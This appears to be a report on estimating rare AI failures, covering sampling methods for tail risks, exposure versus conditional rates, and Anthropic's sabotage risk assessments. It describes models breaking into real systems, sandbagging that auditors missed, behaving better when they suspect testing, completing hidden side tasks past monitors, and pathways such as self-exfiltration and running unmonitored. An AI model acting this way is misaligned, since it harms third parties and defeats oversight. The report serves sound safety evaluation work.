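A model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply, so testing each request once can make a model look safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get past their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

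Brute-force sampling on this scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by comparing its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference while it wrote. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe version

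Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's elicitation probability is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights vary between answers, and a few very large ones make the estimate unreliable. To limit this, the team made the unsafe version no more different from the original than necessary, for example by letting the original model finish an answer that the unsafe version had begun.

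The estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The team could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95 percent of the time. However, the main comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures, where the method would save the most samples.

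Because the estimates took less compute, the team could also check how much wording matters. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make the request more likely to elicit harm. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewrite. A condition defined by topic can therefore include queries that differ by a factor of 200,000 in how likely they are to elicit misbehavior, so a stress test with one wording per request may badly misjudge the conditional rate.

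The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before responding. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations but haven't tested the extension.

### The claim of 30 times fewer runs

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend Qwen 3 4B's scores for every possible next token with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. A setting called α controls the blend, from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extend the trend to α = 1.

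Once the compliance rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases. If the blended model complies 10 percent of the time at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 1 in 100,000.

The figure of 30 comes from a sorting task. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, and asked which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. A method could separate them perfectly even if all its estimates were ten times too high, so the result doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

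For the same reason, the figure isn't directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold gain that Angell and colleagues report, which concerns how close the estimates come to the true probability. Pernice and Aranguri's method beat importance sampling on the sorting task, but their version of importance sampling drew answers directly from the unsafe copy, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to keep the two models close. The comparison also covers just one small model, and the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Importance sampling doesn't depend on such a pattern, and its estimates are correct on average as long as the unsafe copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

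### Conditions that no one has sampled or imagined

None of these methods can estimate how often a condition occurs if no one has sampled or imagined it. Sampling from an unsafe model can show how often the original model fails on a given query, but not how often users will send that query. Importance sampling over queries needs the query's share of deployment traffic as an input, and if that share is ten times too low, the estimate will also be ten times too low.

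Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployed queries come from the same population, and they didn't study what happens when the populations differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two populations can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst-case scores that differ by any amount.

ARC has suggested testing a model on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible deployment situation at least a small probability. This could reveal that a model would do something catastrophic in a situation no one had thought of. But the estimated probability of misbehavior would depend on how the tester spread the inputs, not on how often the situation will arise in deployment.

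A tester who had imagined the message board in the Hugging Face incident could have simulated it and measured how often agents joined an attack. The tester would still have had to guess how often agents would create such a board. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using live traffic to track how close the model is to failing. The sample would then include a new condition once it started to occur, but that may be too late if the first occurrence does serious harm.

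## Which rate each kind of safety claim needs

Exposure is hard to estimate, but only some safety claims depend on it. To claim that a model will cause few incidents, a developer has to know how often dangerous conditions arise in deployment. The rarity of those conditions doesn't support a claim that the model withstands attackers, because attackers create them on purpose.

The table matches five common claims with the quantities they need, and with figures that can't support them alone.

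| Claim | What it needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents will be few | Overall rate and number of tasks | A conditional rate without the exposure |
| No catastrophic act will occur over the whole deployment | Rate of catastrophic acts and number of tasks | A low rate of mild misbehavior |
| The model withstands attackers | Success rate of the best attack and number of attempts | A low overall rate |
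| The model has no hidden harmful aim | Chance that testing would have exposed such an aim | A low rate of any kind |
| The new model is safer than the last | Rates, exposure and severity for both models | A fall in one rate |

### Few incidents, or no catastrophe

Using the wrong rate can make an incident forecast too high or too low. In the earlier password example, the correct forecast was about 30 incidents a day in 10 million tasks. Applying the stress-test rate of 20 percent to every task gives 2 million, and applying the baseline rate gives 10.

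A claim that no catastrophic act will ever occur is much harder to support. If r is now the rate of catastrophic acts only, the chance of getting through N independent tasks without one is (1 − r)^N. For that chance to be at least 95 percent, r can't exceed about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, a sample of n tasks with no catastrophic acts shows that r is probably below 3/n. The sample would therefore have to be about 58 times as large as the deployment.

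No developer can run such a test, so the claim has to rest partly on other evidence, for example that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe or that safeguards would stop it.

### Attackers and hidden aims

Suppose one conversation in a million contains a serious attack, and every attack works. The misbehavior rate across all conversations is then one in a million, but it is that low only because few people attacked.

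In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Checking that claim requires knowing how many hours skilled attackers spent and how often they succeeded. The difficulty can also change after release, as attackers learn from each other.

The claim that a model has no hidden aim is even harder to support, because the baseline and conditional rates describe behavior, and a model waiting for the right moment to act could score zero on both. Support for the claim depends on how likely the tests were to expose such an aim. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden aim at 1 percent before testing, and the tests find nothing. The chance falls to about 0.05 percent if the tests would expose 95 percent of models with such an aim, but only to about 0.9 percent if they would expose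 10 percent.

Researchers can estimate this detection rate by deliberately giving a model a flaw and checking whether an audit finds it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several such exercises. In one, an automated auditor identified the planted behavior in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on research, which is among the behaviors that most worry Anthropic.

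The models in these exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one exercise involved extensive work by researchers to make the flaw hard to find. The detection rate for a capable model that conceals its aim could be much lower than 70 percent.

### Safer than the last model

A new model can improve on one rate and get worse on another. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 was much more honest about its coding work than Opus 4.7, but that its failure rate on prompt injections rose from 0.07 to 0.26 percent in one comparison.

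The two changes may have the same cause. Anthropic had found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz suspects that leaving it out also made the model easier to fool. Opus 4.8 may well be safer for someone who gives it only trusted files, but it may not be for someone who lets it read email from strangers.

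People also give more capable models different work. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly took fewer misaligned actions than earlier models, but in *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz says that people will probably give it more important tasks with less supervision because it is more capable. He agrees with Anthropic that a model can be the best aligned so far and also have the most dangerous failures. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks and each incident does twice the harm, the total harm triples.

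### The argument from a clean record

Developers often argue that a model with a clean or nearly clean record in ordinary use will hardly ever do anything severe. The argument has four premises:

1. The sample represents the deployment.
2. The sample is large enough for the claim.
3. Severe misbehavior arises in the same contexts as mild misbehavior.
4. The model behaves the same way when it thinks no one is watching.

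Samples usually represent some uses much better than others. In February 2026, Anthropic was automatically checking at least 10 percent of the prompts that most of its employees gave Claude Code, its coding tool. It had no comparable monitoring for sabotage in outside customers' use, and relied on users and researchers to report problems. A clean record from that period is therefore better evidence about work inside Anthropic than about work elsewhere.

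Whether a sample is large enough depends on how much use the claim covers. A million tasks without a failure are enough to show that an office assistant handling 1,000 tasks a day will probably fail at most about once a year, but far too few for a service that handles a billion.

Severe acts can also be concentrated in settings that a general sample barely covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It missed the fourth at first because it had overlooked some transcripts.

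Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other work. It found the same four cases and nothing else as severe, which is a rate of 1 in 120 million. A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had a 99 percent chance of containing no break-in.

Direct evidence counts against the premise that models behave the same way unobserved. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools for reading Mythos Preview's internal activity showed that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of behavioral-test transcripts without writing this down. Mowshowitz reports that suppressing the internal signals linked to such suspicions in Opus 4.8 moderately increased misaligned behavior. Opus 4.8 therefore behaved well in tests partly because it suspected it was being tested.

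Records of ordinary use are less vulnerable to this problem, because models seldom suspect they are being tested there. But a model could still assume that someone monitors its work. Anthropic accepts that a model with a harmful goal might decide it can't risk discovery, and do nothing noticeable for months after release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely in current models, because it would expect earlier, clumsier models to have failed in ways that gave a warning.

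### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz thinks that counting a model's failures in routine work can't establish the kind of alignment that matters once a model could cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes that kind from "mundane alignment", which is whether a model behaves well enough for practical work, and thinks GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the mundane kind.

He also thinks that years of honest dealing are only modest evidence that someone would never steal, whereas one theft is almost conclusive evidence that they would. In his review of Opus 4.8, he similarly says that the true risk can keep rising as models become more capable, until a disaster happens, and that the absence of a disaster so far only slightly offsets this.

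The best reply is that ordinary work contains small versions of dangerous temptations, such as blocked commands, stray credentials, and tasks that are easier to fake than to finish. A model that pursued a harmful goal everywhere would have to pass up these chances or hide every attempt to use them. Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that a consistent harmful goal would probably have left signs. It also counts Opus 4.6's wrong dates and accidental file deletions as indirect evidence that the model wasn't reliable enough to hide a goal across so many interactions.

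This reply holds for goals that are active in most situations, but not for misbehavior that needs a rare trigger, and it weakens as models become more reliable. Everyday data can support a claim that incidents will be few, but Mowshowitz is right that it falls well short of supporting a claim about catastrophe.

### The argument from a bad stress-test result

The opposite argument is that a model that fails in a stress test may fail the same way in deployment. This argument depends on the assumptions that the test condition can arise in real use, that the model took the scenario as real, and that similar scenarios would also produce failures. Critics who discount stress tests usually deny at least one of these assumptions.

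How common the condition is can depend on which part of the scenario matters. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies of simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The full scenarios may be improbable, but models routinely label transcripts. For example, Anthropic used Claude models as graders and monitors when it trained and tested Opus 4.6. Models therefore often have the opportunity to mislabel, though no one knows how often they have a motive to do it.

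The four break-ins are the best argument for taking failures in obvious simulations seriously, even though a model may do things in a game that it wouldn't do in earnest. The evaluation setup described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic's models did real damage to the security of third parties while they had reason to think the situation was fake.

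The worry about freak scenarios is the most serious of the three, because testers who revise a scenario until it produces failures may end up with one unlike any other. They can check for this by writing new variants of the scenario and reporting the results for all of them.

Even a very unusual result can refute the claim that a model never does something, but it doesn't show how often the model will do it. It shows only that the overall rate is at least qc, where q is how often the condition occurs and c is how often the model misbehaves when it does. If c is 50 percent and q is 1 in 10 million, that minimum is 1 in 20 million. If q is unknown, the minimum could be almost zero.

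A single failure therefore matters much more for a claim that a catastrophic act will never happen than for a claim that incidents will be few. It's often still reasonable to expect few incidents after a failure, because the condition that led to it may be very rare. But anyone who claims that a catastrophic act will never happen can no longer argue that the model wouldn't do such a thing, and has to show instead that the condition won't arise, that the model's attempt would fail, or that safeguards would stop it in time.

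### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 shows how these arguments work together in practice. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judges the risk "very low but not negligible". One way to write out what that judgment depends on is:

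rate of successful sabotage = q × c × chance that an attempt works × chance that no one stops it in time

Anthropic doesn't put numbers on these terms, but its evidence bears on each.

Anthropic begins by arguing that Opus 4.6 has no coherent harmful goal, meaning one it would pursue across a wide range of ordinary interactions. Evidence about the baseline rate comes from earlier models' records and monitoring of the new model's early use, while evidence about the conditional rate comes from simulated scenarios and a small set of planted opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic adds that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such a goal, so this part of the case depends on how well Anthropic's tests detect one.

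The case is weaker for context-dependent misalignment, in which a model acts on a harmful goal only in a narrow set of situations. Anthropic says this part of the case depends more on which scenarios it tested, and it assumes there may be rare forms it hasn't found.

At that point the argument needs an exposure estimate, and Anthropic relies on judgment for it. Anthropic considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the unusual contexts that trigger misbehavior would overlap with the best opportunities for sabotage. The amount of overlap greatly affects the estimate. Suppose triggers and opportunities each occur in one task in 100,000. They coincide in one task in 10 billion if they are independent, but in one in 100,000 if every trigger comes with an opportunity. They might well go together, for example if a model working on sensitive safety research learns that it will be replaced.

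Some of the evidence on whether an attempt would work comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. This is reassuring mainly about plans that need several such successes, since a plan that needed five in a row would work about once in 5,000 tries.

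Monitoring is also better at stopping repeated attempts. If each attempt fits in a single prompt and the monitor recognizes every attempt it sees, checking 10 percent of prompts gives a 10 percent chance of catching a single attempt, a 65 percent chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 44. Employees' observations and code review also help catch attempts. Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of attempts would usually be enough, because it would then look for the rest. It also acknowledges that it hadn't tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

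Anthropic applies this reasoning to eight pathways to catastrophe, and rates how much each factor reduces the risk:

| Pathway | How often the model must misbehave | Lack of propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Often | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Seldom | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | Seldom | Moderate | Moderate |
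| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderately often | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside servers | Seldom | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running itself unmonitored inside Anthropic | Moderately often | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Influencing government decisions | Often | Strong | Weak |

Propensity counts as a strong factor only for pathways that require the model to misbehave often or moderately often. This makes sense because testing would probably reveal a tendency to misbehave in thousands of tasks but might miss a tendency to misbehave once.

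The pathway in which the model runs itself unmonitored inside Anthropic is the least protected. Anthropic rates both monitoring and the chance that staff would notice unexplained use of computing power as weak there. It rates lack of propensity as only a moderate factor, and says that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. Its conclusion therefore depends mainly on the model's limited capability and lack of propensity, including the judgment that triggers would rarely coincide with opportunities.

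Limited capability is a temporary defense. None of the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But Anthropic described its case that the model lacked that level of autonomy as more tenuous than for any earlier model.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic relies too heavily on the absence of "coherent goals or propensities", a phrase it used again for Opus 4.8. He thinks Claude clearly has such a propensity, because it is reluctant to help people it considers harmful, and it might consider some governments harmful. If he is right, a model could undermine a government's decisions because of values its developer deliberately gave it, and a search for hidden goals wouldn't reveal the problem.

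### How the rating has changed

Anthropic has issued four main assessments of this kind in less than a year:

| Date | Main model | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

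Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, and less reassurance against other harms. Samuel Bowman, who led the work, said afterward that the usual division of a safety argument into capability, alignment and control had proved inadequate. According to a summary of his talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if no one monitored them.

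By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was better at working around restrictions, that the company's monitoring had improved, and that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, because the company's tests would probably have detected coherent misalignment. That conclusion depends on how accurately Anthropic estimated what its tests would detect.

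Axios reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month also breaks the risk down more formally. According to a LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the report separates known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects most situations, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. The risk from each is the product of three factors, which correspond roughly to whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would fail.

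Anthropic relies on different factors for each kind of misalignment. Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that it would do little harm and that safeguards would probably contain it. Misalignment that affects most situations should raise the baseline rate unless the model hides it. Anthropic considers this kind very unlikely to exist, but thinks safeguards are only somewhat likely to contain it if it does. Context-dependent misalignment has a high conditional rate but low exposure, and for this kind Anthropic relies on low expected harm and on safeguards.

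Part of the argument about safeguards depends on four steps. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and Anthropic would respond in time. If each step has a 90 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 percent.

Most of the argument also relies on the claim that current models are bad at misbehaving covertly. If that claim is wrong, finding no evidence of misalignment means much less, and several estimates are too low at once. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations. The others are that propensities might change suddenly with scale, that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

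Outside scrutiny has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their assessment for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

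### What safety cases and the EU Code ask for

Safety engineers would want more than a record without failures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for advanced AI with those in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to treat a model as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

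One recommended approach is for a developer to identify possible sources of harm, assess how probable and how severe the harm is, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The developer then controls and monitors those risks from the start of development until the system is retired. In this report's terms, the developer must estimate exposure, conditional rates and severity for each hazard, and re-estimate them whenever the model or its use changes.

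Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 partly does this. To examine whether training could have created harmful goals, for example, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might reward seeking power. No environment that it managed to score got more than 18. But one model's scores for the environments used to train its successor are weak evidence, and the report ranks the protections in words without estimating how often any hazard would arise.

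The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most serious risks, developers who sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate models' propensities as well as their capabilities, and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. A conditional rate alone can't provide that probability, because harm also depends on exposure. But the Code allows qualitative estimates, so a developer can describe a risk in words without publishing a conditional or baseline rate.
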